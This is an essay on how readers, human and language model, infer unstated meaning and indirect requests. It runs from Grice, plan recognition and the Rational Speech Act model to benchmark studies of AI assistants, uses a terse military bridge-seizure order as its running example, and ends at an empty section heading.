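# How Language Models Infer Unstated Meaning, and What That Implies for Terse Military Orders

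## What a short order says and what it leaves out

A military order is an instruction from a commander to a subordinate. Full written orders can run to many pages, but once an operation is under way commanders often cut a tasking to a few words. They drop the articles, the subjects and the reasons, and rely on the reader's training and knowledge of the situation for the rest. The result is a terse order. Take this invented one:

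> SEIZE BRIDGE NLT 0600. BDE CROSSES 0630

NLT means "no later than" and BDE means "brigade", a formation of a few thousand soldiers with their vehicles. The commander has given an action, an object and a deadline, then a second action and its time. He has not said who is to seize the bridge or which bridge he means. He also has not connected the two sentences by saying that the brigade will cross by the bridge.

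An officer with the right training fills these gaps almost without noticing.

| Wording | What the commander states | What a trained officer adds |
|---|---|---|
| SEIZE | Take control of something | This is an order, and it is for my unit |
| BRIDGE | A bridge | The one on last night's map; it is still standing and we do not hold it yet |
| NLT 0600 | A deadline | Today, in the time zone headquarters uses; earlier is fine, and we stay there afterwards |
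| BDE CROSSES | A brigade will cross something | Our own brigade, over this bridge, with its vehicles |
| 0630 | A time | We have half an hour to clear the road and look for demolition charges |
| The full stop | Nothing | The second sentence is the reason for the first |

The most important unstated requirement is that the bridge must still carry vehicles at 0630, which does not come from any single word in the order. An officer who understands this will not call artillery onto the span. He will drag wrecks off the roadway, and if he finds the deck cracked he will report it at once, because headquarters then needs another crossing. A subordinate who takes the bridge at 0545 and leaves a hole in it has met the order's literal terms, but the brigade cannot cross.

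Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies how context shapes meaning. Pragmatic inference is working out what a sender means from the words, the context and the assumption that the sender is cooperative, as the officer has just done.

### Grice on implied meaning

Most accounts of this kind of reading go back to the British philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he observed that talk is normally a joint effort with some accepted purpose, so people expect each other to contribute what the exchange requires at that point. He called this the cooperative principle. Davies (2000) gives the example of someone who asks whether there is another pint of milk and is told, "I'm going to the supermarket in five minutes." The answer doesn't mention milk, but a hearer who assumes cooperation concludes that the milk has run out and that more is on its way. In the same way,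 a company commander who radios for fuel and hears "CONVOY AT CROSSROADS 0400" concludes that the convoy has his fuel.

Grice placed four groups of maxims under the principle and gave each an everyday parallel from outside conversation. Under Quantity, a speaker should give as much information as the purpose needs and no more. Someone who needs four screws to mend a car expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. The bridge order doesn't mention the enemy, so the officer supposes that headquarters has learned nothing new about them. Under Quality, a speaker should say only what he believes is true and has adequate evidence for. A cook who needs sugar does not expect to be handed salt, and the officer likewise takes 0630 to be the real plan, not a time invented to hurry him.

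Relation is the maxim "be relevant", and most of the inference in the example depends on it. Someone mixing a cake does not expect a helper to hand him a good book. Likewise, the officer does not expect to be told a brigade's timetable unless it bears on his task, and the obvious connection is that the brigade needs his bridge. Manner covers clarity, brevity and orderliness. Grice's parallel is a partner who makes clear what he is contributing and does it promptly. In the military order, the seizure is mentioned before the crossing because it happens first.

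Grice had mostly the exchange of information in mind, but he thought that purpose too narrow and wanted his scheme to cover "influencing or directing the actions of others" as well. One difficulty in applying it to orders is that the maxims can clash. In one of his examples, a man planning a holiday asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is less specific than he needs, so he infers that the speaker does not know the town and could not be more exact without going beyond his evidence. In ordinary talk, a gap like this is a clue. An omission in a terse order is weaker evidence, because such orders leave out so much. A missing grid reference may mean that the location is obvious, that headquarters does not have it, or just that somebody was in a hurry.

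What a speaker conveys without saying it Grice called an implicature. He insisted that a hearer must be able to reconstruct it by argument, even if in practice he grasps it in a flash. For the bridge the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The commander has told me that the brigade crosses at 0630.
2. I have no reason to think that he has stopped cooperating.
3. Telling me this would be pointless unless the crossing depended on my bridge.
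4. He knows that I can see this, and he has done nothing to stop me thinking it.
5. So he means me to understand that the brigade will cross by my bridge.

A speaker can also take back an implicature, which is called cancellation. If a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner, the driver will gather that the garage is, or at least may be, open. The passer-by can add "but it shuts on Sundays" without contradicting himself. Suppose the second half of the order had been "BDE CROSSES 0630 AT FORD 2 KM NORTH". The two halves would still be consistent, but the brigade would no longer need the bridge, and the officer might start to wonder whether the aim was to keep the enemy off it. Context can also cancel an implicature without any extra words. An officer who had watched engineers lay a pontoon upstream for the brigade might never have drawn the original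 inference.

Grice added that implicatures are often indeterminate, because several different suppositions would each make sense of what the speaker said. For example, "The bridge must carry vehicles" does not specify which vehicles, and a deck that holds trucks may not hold tanks. The maxims do not settle the question either, so the officer goes by what the brigade drives. Anyone scoring a reader's answers has to accept that some reasonable questions about an order have no single right answer.

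### Indirect requests and common ground

Philosophers call something a person does by speaking, such as promising, warning or asking, a speech act. The grammatical form of a sentence does not always match what the speaker is doing. *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of tests for language software, gives the example "Can you open the window?", which may be a question about ability or a request, depending on the context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paul Grice* points out that someone who hears "Could you close the door?" does not usually answer "Yes" but closes the door. The American philosopher John Searle, whose analysis of these cases in the 1970s became standard, described them as one speech act performed by way of another. A request phrased as a question, a hint or a statement of need is called an indirect request.

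On a military radio net, the meaning of a message can depend on who sends it, when, and who reads it. "CAN YOU REACH BRIDGE BY 0600" from a planner the evening before is a real question, and "no" is a useful answer. From the battalion commander at 0430, with the column halted on the road, it is an order to move. "BDE CROSSES 0630" is a statement in form, but it obliges the unit on the bridge to have the road clear by then. To a clerk who keeps the log at another headquarters, it is only news. The sender's rank helps, because a message from a superior is probably an order, but superiors also send reports and warnings, often in the same clipped grammar.

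So far the officer and the commander have agreed on many things that neither mentioned. Grice listed what a hearer needs to work out an implicature: the conventional meaning of the words and what they refer to, the cooperative principle, the context, and other background knowledge. Both parties must have all of these available, and both must know or assume that they do. Later writers, among them the philosopher Robert Stalnaker and the psychologist Herbert Clark, call this shared information common ground. Old friends can understand "The usual place at eight" without further explanation, but a stranger wouldn't know where to go. "BRIDGE" works in the same way between two officers who have studied the same map.

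Dropping the articles makes the reader rely even more on common ground. Grice observed that someone who reports that X "is meeting a woman this evening" normally suggests that she is not X's wife. The hearer infers this from "a", just as the officer would infer from "the bridge" that he ought to know which one, but the order uses neither article.

Grice's own military example is shorter still. In a story that is probably apocryphal, a British general who had captured Sind, in what is now Pakistan, sent home the single Latin word *Peccavi*, "I have sinned". To understand it, the reader had to know Latin, know roughly where the general had been fighting, and notice the pun on "I have Sind". In Grice's view, the message was also a confession only if its readers could suppose that the general had, for example, disobeyed orders in taking Sind.

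### Four things the reader supplies

Understanding an order has several parts, and a reader can get one right and another wrong, so it is useful to distinguish four of them.

The force of a message is whether the sender is ordering, requesting or reporting. A reader who mistakes the order "BDE CROSSES 0630" for a report does nothing about the road.

Implied content is what the sender conveys beyond the words, here that the brigade will use the bridge. A recipient may understand that he has been given an order but miss this implication, so he takes the bridge on time and then blocks it with his own trucks.

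Purpose is the goal that explains why the instruction was given, in this case to get the brigade to the far bank. It overlaps with implied content, and the second sentence of this order partly reveals it. But an implicature, for Grice, requires a speaker who thinks the hearer can work it out, while a purpose exists whether or not anyone means to communicate it. The commander may never have considered the weight limit of a damaged span. His subordinate has to, because a bridge that bears only light vehicles defeats the purpose. A goal that appears nowhere in the instruction is an unstated purpose.

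Technical meaning is the sense that military usage has fixed for a word or abbreviation, such as NLT, BDE or the task verb "seize". It is learned convention, not implicature. On Grice's account, a hearer must know what words conventionally mean before he can work out what a speaker implies by them. A reader who has not been taught that NLT means "no later than" has to guess, even if he assumes the sender is being cooperative. The cancellation test supports the same distinction, because an implicature can be cancelled without contradicting what was said. Adding "BDE CROSSES 0630 AT FORD" leaves the first sentence of the order unchanged, while "NLT 0600, BUT 0700 WILL DO" contradicts the deadline and replaces it with another.

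Armies manage these conventions deliberately. The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) includes a term only if an ordinary dictionary's definition is inadequate for the department's use. Under its rules, a definition should state what a term is but not how or why people use it, so the definitions don't give purposes. (The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library* lists a newer edition from December 2025.) The U.S. Army's *FM 1-02.1* directs commanders and staffs from company to corps to use it as their dictionary when they give instructions to subordinate units. An older Army manual, *FMI 5-0.1*, also separates tasks from purposes, with tactical tasks in one table and sample purpose verbs in another.

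The distinction matters because the two failures have different causes and remedies. If a reader misreads a word because he does not know the convention, a glossary corrects the error. But a reader can know every word and still miss the implicature, in which case he needs more information about the situation or better reasoning about it. Both readers may take the same wrong action at the bridge, so testers cannot identify the cause from the final action alone.

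### Where orders state their purpose

Orders come in several forms, which differ in how much of their purpose they make explicit. The fullest is the operation order. The Civil Air Patrol, the civilian auxiliary of the US Air Force, teaches it in five paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, service support, and command and signal. In US practice, the mission paragraph ends with a "why", and the execution paragraph begins with the commander's intent. Under the older Army guidance in *Military Decision Making Process*, the intent does not repeat the mission's "why". For the bridge, the mission might be to seize it so that the brigade can cross, and the intent might describe what the brigade will do on the other side.

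A fragmentary order, or FRAGO, changes an operation order that is already in force. It has no fixed format. Staffs usually shorten the five-paragraph form and include only what has changed, so anything they leave out normally stays the same. The situation paragraph usually gives the reason for the change and the higher commander's intent. Small units may get only one to two hours to plan after such an order, compared with four to eight hours in a short planning exercise at an Army school, according to *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning in a Time Constrained Environment* (Perez, 2025).

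The bridge order looks most like a radio message, which has no paragraph reserved for purpose, so a sender who wants to convey the purpose has to add words for it. This sender added three, "BDE CROSSES 0630."

The officer therefore falls back on the commander's intent, the part of an order that states the operation's purpose and the result the commander wants. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Australian Defence Force's 2024 doctrine, which defines it as a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state", where the end state is the situation that should exist when the operation is over. In Marine Corps doctrine, according to the Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent*, the intent exists so that subordinates can depart from the original plan when something unforeseen happens and still serve the higher commander's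 aims.

Doctrines differ on how much belongs in the intent. The Australian definition includes the method, while the older US Army guidance leaves it to the concept of operations, the part of the order that describes how the force will carry out the mission. For the bridge, even a short intent would be enough: "Purpose: get the brigade over the river before enemy reserves arrive. End state: brigade on the east bank, bridge open to traffic." The last four words state the constraint that the officer previously had to infer.

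Intent has this weight because of mission command, in which leaders set out the outcome they want and the risk they will accept, and leave on-the-spot decisions to subordinates. Hepworth and colleagues trace it to the Prussian army and report that NATO has adopted it as its command philosophy. They also cite research that finds considerable differences in how Western militaries apply it. The Australian doctrine summarises a mission order as "what not how" and treats the commander's intent as essential to mission command.

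By this standard the bridge order is incomplete on its own, but in practice the officer usually also has the operation order and has heard the intent at the briefing. "Unstated" can therefore mean that the purpose is missing from the message but given in a higher-level document, or that it is missing everywhere. In the first case the reader can remember the purpose or look it up, and only in the second must he infer it. A language model given only the seven items of the bridge order faces a harder problem than the officer did.

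### What a language model starts from

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. Developers train it on a very large amount of mostly general text, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System for Military Operations* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes using such a model to interpret operational plans during mission analysis. Earlier language software, as Ma and colleagues recount, matched its input against handwritten rules, so an engineer could enter the military sense of "seize" directly. A language model instead learns most conventions from its training text. General text includes many indirect requests and much about lorries and damaged bridges, but it uses "seize" and "secure" mostly in their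 civilian senses and contains far more full sentences with reasons attached than clipped tasking. No training text can contain tonight's map. One would therefore expect a model to find the force of an order and its everyday implications easier than its technical vocabulary, and to depend on the prompt for whatever the officer knows from the briefing.

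## How a reader works out what was not said

Grice held that a hearer must be able to reach an implicature by reasoning, but he described that reasoning informally. A step such as "he has done nothing to stop me thinking it" was too vague to program into a computer. Later researchers made the steps more exact in two ways. Around 1980, computer scientists treated an utterance as one move in the speaker's plan, which the hearer has to reconstruct. Since 2012, cognitive scientists have treated an utterance as a choice of wording, which the hearer interprets by considering what the speaker would have said if he had meant something else.

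### The order as part of a plan

A customer asks a shop clerk "Where are the steaks?" and the clerk answers "How many do you want?" The clerk has worked out that the customer wants steaks and has decided to fetch them himself. Perrault and Allen (1980) use this exchange in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* to explain plan recognition, in which a hearer infers the goal behind an utterance and helps achieve it. They tested the idea with a program that simulated an information clerk at a railway station.

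Such a program needs a description of every action that might come up, listing its preconditions, which must hold before it can succeed, and its effects. To pass the salt you must have the salt, and afterwards the other person has it. The hearer then applies a few rules to what the speaker said. If the speaker wants an action, he probably wants its effects. If he wants some condition to hold, he may want an action that requires it. The hearer also works backwards from any goal he already expects the speaker to have, and looks for a place where the two chains of inference meet.

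An officer could read the bridge order by the same rules:

1. Headquarters wants my unit to seize the bridge.
2. If we seize it we will hold it, so headquarters probably wants us to hold it.
3. A brigade can't safely use a bridge that the enemy holds. Our holding it is a precondition of crossing there, so headquarters may want a crossing.
4. I also know that the brigade crosses at 0630. Working back from that goal, the brigade needs a crossing that we control, and this bridge would be one.
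5. Crossing has other preconditions, including a deck that bears the vehicles and a clear road. Nobody has told me to provide these, but the plan fails without them.

At step 5 the officer moves from interpreting to helping. If a driver asks the way to the nearest service station and you know it has closed, you should tell him so, because directions alone won't get him petrol. Similarly, an officer who reports a cracked deck tells headquarters something it needs to know but didn't ask about.

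The plans these rules produce are only plausible, so the program also rates them. It lowers a plan's rating if the preconditions of an action already under way are false, if someone in the plan can't do his part, or if an action would achieve something that is already true. If the officer's unit already holds the bridge he has in mind, seizing it would achieve nothing, so he should suspect that headquarters means a different bridge. When several incompatible inferences are possible, the program divides the rating among them. For example, if the message were only "SEIZE BRIDGE", headquarters might want to cross the river, or it might only want to stop the enemy from crossing, in which case a hole in the deck would not matter.

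Perrault and Allen distinguish helping a speaker from understanding what he meant to communicate. Someone who hears "Can you tell me the secret?" may take it as a plain question, guess that the speaker wants to know the secret, and helpfully tell him. If he instead recognizes that the speaker intended him to make that guess, he has understood a request. The program uses the same rules in both cases, but for the request it puts "the speaker wants me to recognize that" before each step. Without that phrase, the steps lead only to an unstated purpose, not to an implicature.

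The approach is limited in practice because somebody has to write down all the actions. It suited a railway information desk because travellers have few goals and their exchanges with the clerk are short. The approach also explains little about the wording itself. The officer reconstructs a plan from "SEIZE BRIDGE", but none of the rules leads him to ask why the commander didn't write "SEIZE BRIDGE INTACT".

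### The order as a choice of words

The Rational Speech Act model, or RSA, is built around that question. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced it in 2012. Unlike a language model, it is a small set of equations that predict how people will interpret an utterance. In its basic form, as *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) explains, it has three layers. Here u is an utterance, w is a possible meaning, P(w) is the prior, and the sign ∝ means "in proportion to":

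- The literal listener rules out meanings that make the utterance false and otherwise keeps his prior. L0(w|u) ∝ T(u,w) × P(w), where T is 1 if u is true of w and 0 if it isn't.
- The speaker prefers utterances that lead the literal listener to the right meaning and cost little to produce. S1(u|w) ∝ exp(a(log L0(w|u) − C(u))), where C(u) is the cost and a sets how consistently the speaker picks the better option.
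- The pragmatic listener hears the utterance and asks who would have chosen it. L1(w|u) ∝ S1(u|w) × P(w).

Suppose the commander either needs the bridge intact or does not care about its condition. He can send "SEIZE BRIDGE", which fits both meanings, or "SEIZE BRIDGE INTACT", which fits only the first and carries an extra penalty c. The penalty could stand for airtime, seconds under fire or the habits of the radio net. In this example, a is 1. The numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them on real orders.

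This example gives both meanings equal priors and adds no penalty for length. A literal listener who hears the short form assigns 0.5 to each meaning, while one who hears the long form assigns 1 to "intact". A commander who needs the bridge intact chooses between the forms in proportion to these probabilities for "intact", so he sends the short form one time in three (0.5 / 1.5). A commander who doesn't care about the bridge's condition always sends the short form, because the long one would be false. A pragmatic listener who hears the short form compares 1/3 with 1 and gives "intact" a probability of (1/3) / (4/3), or 0.25.

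When c is 2, the weight of the long form falls from 1 to exp(−2), about 0.14. The commander who needs the bridge intact then sends the short form 79% of the time (0.5 / 0.635), and the listener assigns "intact" a probability of 0.79 / 1.79, or 0.44.

The second sentence of the order, "BDE CROSSES 0630", gives headquarters a reason to want the bridge intact. One way to include this is to raise the prior for "intact" to 0.8, which then enters the calculation twice, once through the literal listener and again at the end. With no penalty for the longer message, a commander who needs the bridge intact sends the short form 44% of the time (0.8 / 1.8). The pragmatic listener compares 0.8 × 0.44 with 0.2 × 1 and gives "intact" a probability of 0.64.

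| Prior for "intact" | Extra cost c | Weight of short form, if he needs it intact | Weight of long form, if he needs it intact | How often he then sends the short form | Reader's probability of "intact" after the short form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

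In every row, the reader ends up less sure that the commander means "intact" than he was at the start, because a commander who needed the bridge intact might have said so. The drop is much smaller when c, the penalty for adding the word, is high. If c keeps rising, the commander omits the word whatever he means, and the reader is left with his prior. The harder a word is to include, the less the reader can infer from its omission, and the more he relies on what he already believed about bridges and brigades.

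*An Incremental Iterated Response Model of Pragmatics* (2018) suggests estimating the cost c from how common an utterance is, whether it is grammatical, or its length. *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?* (2024) uses the logarithm of the length. By that formula, going from two words to three gives a c of only about 0.41, and with equal priors the reader reaches 0.30. A c of 2 therefore represents much more pressure than one extra word would normally create. The result also depends on a. At a = 4, equal priors give 0.06 when c is 0 and 0.50 when c is 2, so a very consistent commander's silence is strong evidence when the extra word adds no cost and almost no evidence when c is 2.

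### What isn't said and what is typical

Stephen Levinson, a British linguist, described a similar tension in *Presumptive Meanings* (2000). He proposed that hearers use quick rules of thumb. One is that what the speaker doesn't say is not so. The commander did not ask for an intact bridge, so by this rule he doesn't need one. Another is that a simple description refers to the typical case. People normally seize bridges to use them, so by this rule "SEIZE BRIDGE" means that the bridge should be usable.

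These rules constantly conflict in a terse order, since it omits nearly everything and describes the rest as simply as possible. Levinson gave the first rule priority, but only where the speaker had a comparable alternative that was about as brief. In RSA, the conflict is a matter of degree. An alternative that takes little effort to say strengthens the inference from silence, and a strong prior strengthens the typical reading. If a commander omits "intact" from an order he had time to write at a desk, the reader can infer something from the omission, but he can infer very little if the order came over a busy radio net.

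Levinson's third rule is that an unusual way of speaking points to an unusual situation. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) illustrates this with two sentences. "Black Bart killed the sheriff" suggests that he did it directly, in some ordinary way, while "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die" suggests something more roundabout. An officer who reads "CAUSE BRIDGE TO COME INTO OUR HANDS" might similarly wonder whether somebody had arranged a surrender. What counts as unusual depends on the channel, though, and a complete, courteous sentence is unusual where everyone clips their messages.

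### Whether language models infer in this way

A language model might reach the right reading without weighing alternatives, so researchers have compared models' answers with people's and with RSA predictions. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) uses a party game. One player sees a number from 0 to 100 on a scale between two opposites, such as hot and cold, and gives a short clue. The other player guesses the number. For 70 on the hot-to-cold scale, one person wrote "Early winter", and the human guesses averaged 76.3. The experiment covered 100 such problems, with 40 human guesses for each.

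The best language models guessed almost as accurately as humans, and their average guesses correlated with people's at above 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then fed the models' guesses through the RSA equations, using alternative clues that the models themselves generated. This did not significantly improve accuracy. The quality of the alternatives made little difference, so poor alternatives were probably not the cause. In many cases, the models had already compared alternative clues in their written reasoning.

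The researchers favor the explanation that the models were overconfident. People's guesses spread over a range, while the models put most of their probability on a few values, and RSA changes little when the listener starts out nearly certain. In the bridge example, a reader who gives "intact" a probability of 0.99 beforehand still gives it 0.98 after reading the short form, even if adding the extra word would have taken no effort. For an order, this overconfidence could matter more than average accuracy. When ten officers disagree about an ambiguous tasking, their disagreement shows that someone should ask headquarters, but that warning is lost if a model gives the same confident answer ten times.

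The RSA equations helped more when the models wrote the clues. People who guessed from clues by Qwen3 32B, a free mid-sized model, missed the target by an average of 15.5 points. Using RSA to choose among the model's candidate clues cut the average error to 11.9 points, and with clues written by people it was 9.0. When Qwen3 32B guessed instead, its RSA clues appeared to work better than the human ones, so a language model may be a poor judge of whether people will understand a message. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) also finds that judging pragmatic language and producing it are partly separate abilities in current models. RSA would suggest a closer link, because its pragmatic listener reasons from a model of the speaker.

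The guessing game doesn't show which part of a failed inference went wrong. Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025) separated prior knowledge from reasoning in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*. They asked three models from 2024 about the prices of kettles, watches and laptops. If a friend complains that his kettle cost $10,000, people conclude that it cost far less and that he found it expensive. The models tended to take such figures literally, and their answers correlated with people's at only 0.37 to 0.53.

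When the researchers asked the language models directly how likely each price was, the answers correlated with people's at about 0.9, so ignorance of prices does not explain the result. An RSA model using those priors produced predictions that correlated with people's readings at above 0.9. But the language models' own readings correlated with the predictions from their own priors at 0.64 at best, so they were not applying the priors as RSA would. Some of the mismatch may come from the method, since the researchers asked for probabilities as typed numbers, and one model mostly gave values near the ends of the scale.

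Showing the models a worked example of RSA-style reasoning raised the correlations to between 0.56 and 0.60, while an example that mentioned only typical prices raised them to between 0.60 and 0.77. If the same holds for orders, reminding a model how river crossings normally go could help more than asking it to reason about the commander's choice of words, but nobody has tested this on the bridge example.

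#### Costs and knowledge

The price experiment also provides evidence on how a speaker's effort affects interpretation. A round number is easier to say than a precise one, so people tend to hear "$50" as "about $50" and "$51" as exactly that. An officer would treat a crossing at 0630 and a crossing at 0627 differently for the same reason. People showed only a small preference of this kind, while the models showed a large one in the opposite direction, favouring exact readings for the round numbers.

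Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke found a related failure with roundabout wording. They wrote 15 short stories, each with a plain and a roundabout version of the same remark, and asked a language model which situation the speaker meant. With a simple prompt, the model nearly always chose the typical situation, whichever version it saw. The researchers then broke the task into steps. The model suggested ordinary ways to describe each situation, and the procedure ruled out any situation that had a simpler description than the one the speaker used, then picked the most likely one left. This method interpreted about 80% of the roundabout remarks correctly, but accuracy on the plain ones fell from nearly perfect to about 80%.

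In a wider test, a similar procedure based on Grice's maxims helped GPT-3.5 Turbo and the small Llama 3.1 8B but not the stronger GPT-4o. All these models are now old, so newer ones may need the help even less.

Neither result shows how a model would interpret the terse order. Both concern a speaker for whom extra words or precision take effort, while the officer must allow for a sender who couldn't add them. *On the Same Wavelength?* treats every clue as requiring the same effort, and *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?* just instructs the model to be brief. A more direct test would keep "SEIZE BRIDGE" fixed, describe the sender as either under fire or with time to spare, and check whether the model's confidence that the bridge must be taken intact changes.

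What the speaker knows matters in a similar way. Suppose there is an even chance that the message comes from a duty officer who doesn't know whether the bridge must stay intact, and so always sends the short form. With equal priors and no penalty for an extra word, the reader's probability for "intact" rises from 0.25 to 0.40, because the sender may have had no information to leave out. The experiments on prices and clues don't test whether readers allow for this either, since the buyer always knows what he paid and the player who gives the clue always knows the number.

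### Fitting behaviour without describing it

A critic can fairly object that RSA may predict the officer's answer without describing how he got it, because nobody does this arithmetic during a radio exchange. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) cites research that supports the objection by showing that people use this kind of reasoning about each other selectively, and some more than others.

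Modellers can accept this and still defend the equations. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) builds a different probabilistic model, based on the theory that hearers look for the most relevant interpretation. It describes this as an "as-if" model, meaning that people understand implicatures as if they were solving the optimization problem. On this view, the equations describe what a reader should conclude from given beliefs and leave open how the brain gets there. According to *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025), such work aims for a mathematical model that is predictive, interpretable and empirically testable. The price study is a good argument for this approach, because RSA separates the prior from the inference, which let the researchers measure each and find that the language models went wrong mainly in the inference.

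The reply is weaker where the modeller can choose the inputs freely. In the bridge example with equal priors, changing c alone can move the answer anywhere between 0.25 and 0.5. Changing the list of alternatives can matter just as much. Suppose the explicit message takes no extra effort to send, and the modeller adds a third that takes no more, "SEIZE BRIDGE ANY CONDITION", which fits only the commander who doesn't care. Both commanders then send the short form one time in three, and the reader's probability for "intact" goes from 0.25 back to 0.5. A good fit is therefore persuasive only if c and the alternatives come from somewhere other than the data the model has to explain. For military orders, they could come from radio logs, which would show how often commanders who needed a bridge intact said so.

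## Whether models recognize indirect requests

Prices and party-game clues test whether a reader can tell what a speaker is describing. The reader of an order must also recognize that the sender wants something done, which the grammar of the message may not show.

### What people do with the literal meaning

If someone asks "Do you know the time?", a listener can reply "It's six" or "Yes, I do. It's six." Clark (1979), in *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, attributed the difference to how seriously the speaker means the literal question. The listener should answer both the question and the request if the speaker means the question seriously, but only the request if the question is just a polite form. Clark tested this by telephoning shops, asking an ordinary question and recording the replies word for word. People often answered both meanings. Clark and Schunk (1980), in *Polite responses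 to polite requests*, concluded that people ordinarily work out both meanings, and that a reply is more polite when it addresses everything the requester meant.

On a radio net, the answer to the literal question can also be useful. Suppose the battalion commander sends "CAN YOU REACH BRIDGE BY 0600" as an order to move. The reply "MOVING NOW, ARRIVE 0610" acknowledges the order and answers the question. A subordinate who sets off without replying obeys the order, but headquarters doesn't know that he will be late.

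From the late 1970s, the psychologist Raymond Gibbs and others found that, in a suitable context, indirect requests take no longer to understand than direct ones. One older account predicts that they should take longer, because hearers work out the literal meaning first and look for another only when it doesn't fit. Gibbs proposed that people understand a familiar form such as "Can you tell me the time?" as a whole, much like an idiom. Clark thought that the literal meaning still plays a part. The telephone replies he collected partly support him, but a reply shows what someone had understood by the time they spoke, not what they understood first.

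Convention can help a hearer recognize "Can you" as a request more quickly, but "It's cold in here" is not a standard way to ask for something, so the hearer needs context, such as who is sitting by the window. Psychologists test such cases with the hinting task, a set of short stories originally written to study people with schizophrenia. In one, a man who is late for an interview tells his wife that the shirt he wants to wear is creased, and the reader has to say what he really means. In a 2024 comparison of language models with people, James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 identified such indirect requests at or above the human level. However, the hinting task asks readers what the speaker meant, which alerts them to look for a hint, whereas an assistant gets no such warning when a user hints at something in the middle of its work.

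### The same task in different words

*Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an email assistant does the same work when a user phrases the request differently. The study used three existing sets of tasks. In EnronQA, the assistant searches someone's mailbox to answer a question. In ToolTalk, it must call the right software tools over a conversation of several turns. In WorkBench, it carries out email tasks in a simulated office.

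A language model rewrote each request in ten styles. For the indirect style, it worked from a list of techniques, such as saying one would like to know something, mentioning what one still lacks, or reporting that someone else has asked.

The comparison works only if the rewritten request still asks for the same thing, so Chen and colleagues ran every rewrite through a series of checks they call gates. A simple program rejected any rewrite that lost a number or a protected detail such as a username. A language model then judged whether the rewrite asked for exactly the same thing as the original and whether it showed the intended style. For indirect requests, the model also judged whether a real person might have typed the message. Two of the researchers labelled 120 rewrites by hand. They agreed on intent every time, and on style and naturalness about four times in five.

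The main model was gpt-5.6-terra. The losses below are in percentage points.

| Task set | What counts as success | Score with original wording | Change with indirect wording | Change with formal wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnronQA, 400 questions | The answer is correct | 92.8% | −3.2 | −1.0 |
| ToolTalk, 50 conversations | The assistant makes every required call and takes no wrong action | 52.7% | −22.4 | −13.9 |
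| WorkBench, 90 tasks | The simulated office ends up exactly as it should | 90.7% | −10.7 | −12.2 |

Of the ten styles, only indirect wording lowered the score significantly on all three sets. Simulated Singapore English, one of four dialects the researchers also tested, did so too, but its results were closer to the threshold for significance. The 1-point loss from formal wording on EnronQA could easily be chance. The researchers tested 14 styles and dialects on each set without correcting for the number of comparisons, so their borderline results deserve little weight, but the losses from indirect wording are well past the threshold.

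The sevenfold difference between ToolTalk and EnronQA overstates how much more harm indirect wording does in ToolTalk, because ToolTalk's scoring is stricter. An EnronQA question needs one right answer, while a ToolTalk conversation has about four user turns and fails if the assistant gets any of them wrong. Suppose an assistant handles 85% of turns correctly and its errors are independent. It then completes 52% of four-turn conversations. If indirect wording lowers its success on each turn by 11 points, to 74%, it completes 30% of conversations, a drop of 22 points. These figures are illustrative, but they are close to the real ones, since the share of required tool calls that gpt-5.6-terra made fell by 11.3 points.

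#### Work left undone

In ToolTalk, neither indirect nor formal wording changed the rate of wrong actions much, so the model's main failure was leaving out tool calls that the task required. If such software turned radio traffic into a task list, it would tend to fail by omitting a task, which a staff officer is less likely to notice than a wrong one.

The WorkBench evidence for omission is mixed. With formal wording, the share of tasks on which the model made no tool call rose from 0.4% to 12.2%, an increase about as large as the drop in accuracy. With indirect wording, that share reached only 1.5%. The model usually made calls, but they matched the correct ones less well, scoring 8.4 points lower on a measure that combines missing and superfluous calls. That measure is a poor indicator of whether tasks fail, because casual wording lowered it by 14.8 points and left accuracy almost unchanged.

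WorkBench rewrites also failed the gates most often. Only 64 of the 90 indirect rewrites passed, mostly because hiding the operation often made it unclear which record it applied to. The results still list 90 tasks for the indirect condition, and it is unclear what the other 26 were. If they used the original wordings, the true loss is larger than 10.7 points. If they were the rejected rewrites, some of the loss comes from requests whose meaning had changed.

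Formal wording may have hurt performance for the same reason as indirect wording. The instructions for the formal style asked for courteous openings such as "Could you please confirm" and "I wanted to check", which are conventional indirect requests. Chen and colleagues also found that indirect rewrites often deleted the original request's main verb, while formal ones usually kept it but frequently moved it into a subordinate clause. They suggest that performance depends on how openly the sentence expresses the request. If so, the result is weak evidence about formal military orders, which express the request openly by putting the verb first, as in "SEIZE BRIDGE".

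Two other models showed the same weakness. In ToolTalk, indirect wording lowered the completion rate by 19.7 points for gpt-5.4-mini and 14.3 points for Kimi-K2.6. Both started lower than gpt-5.6-terra, so as a share of the conversations they could originally complete, the losses were 53% and 36%, compared with 43% for gpt-5.6-terra, the strongest of the three. The study compares each model only with itself, not with human assistants doing the same tasks, so it doesn't show how much of the loss people would share.

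### The same words in different situations

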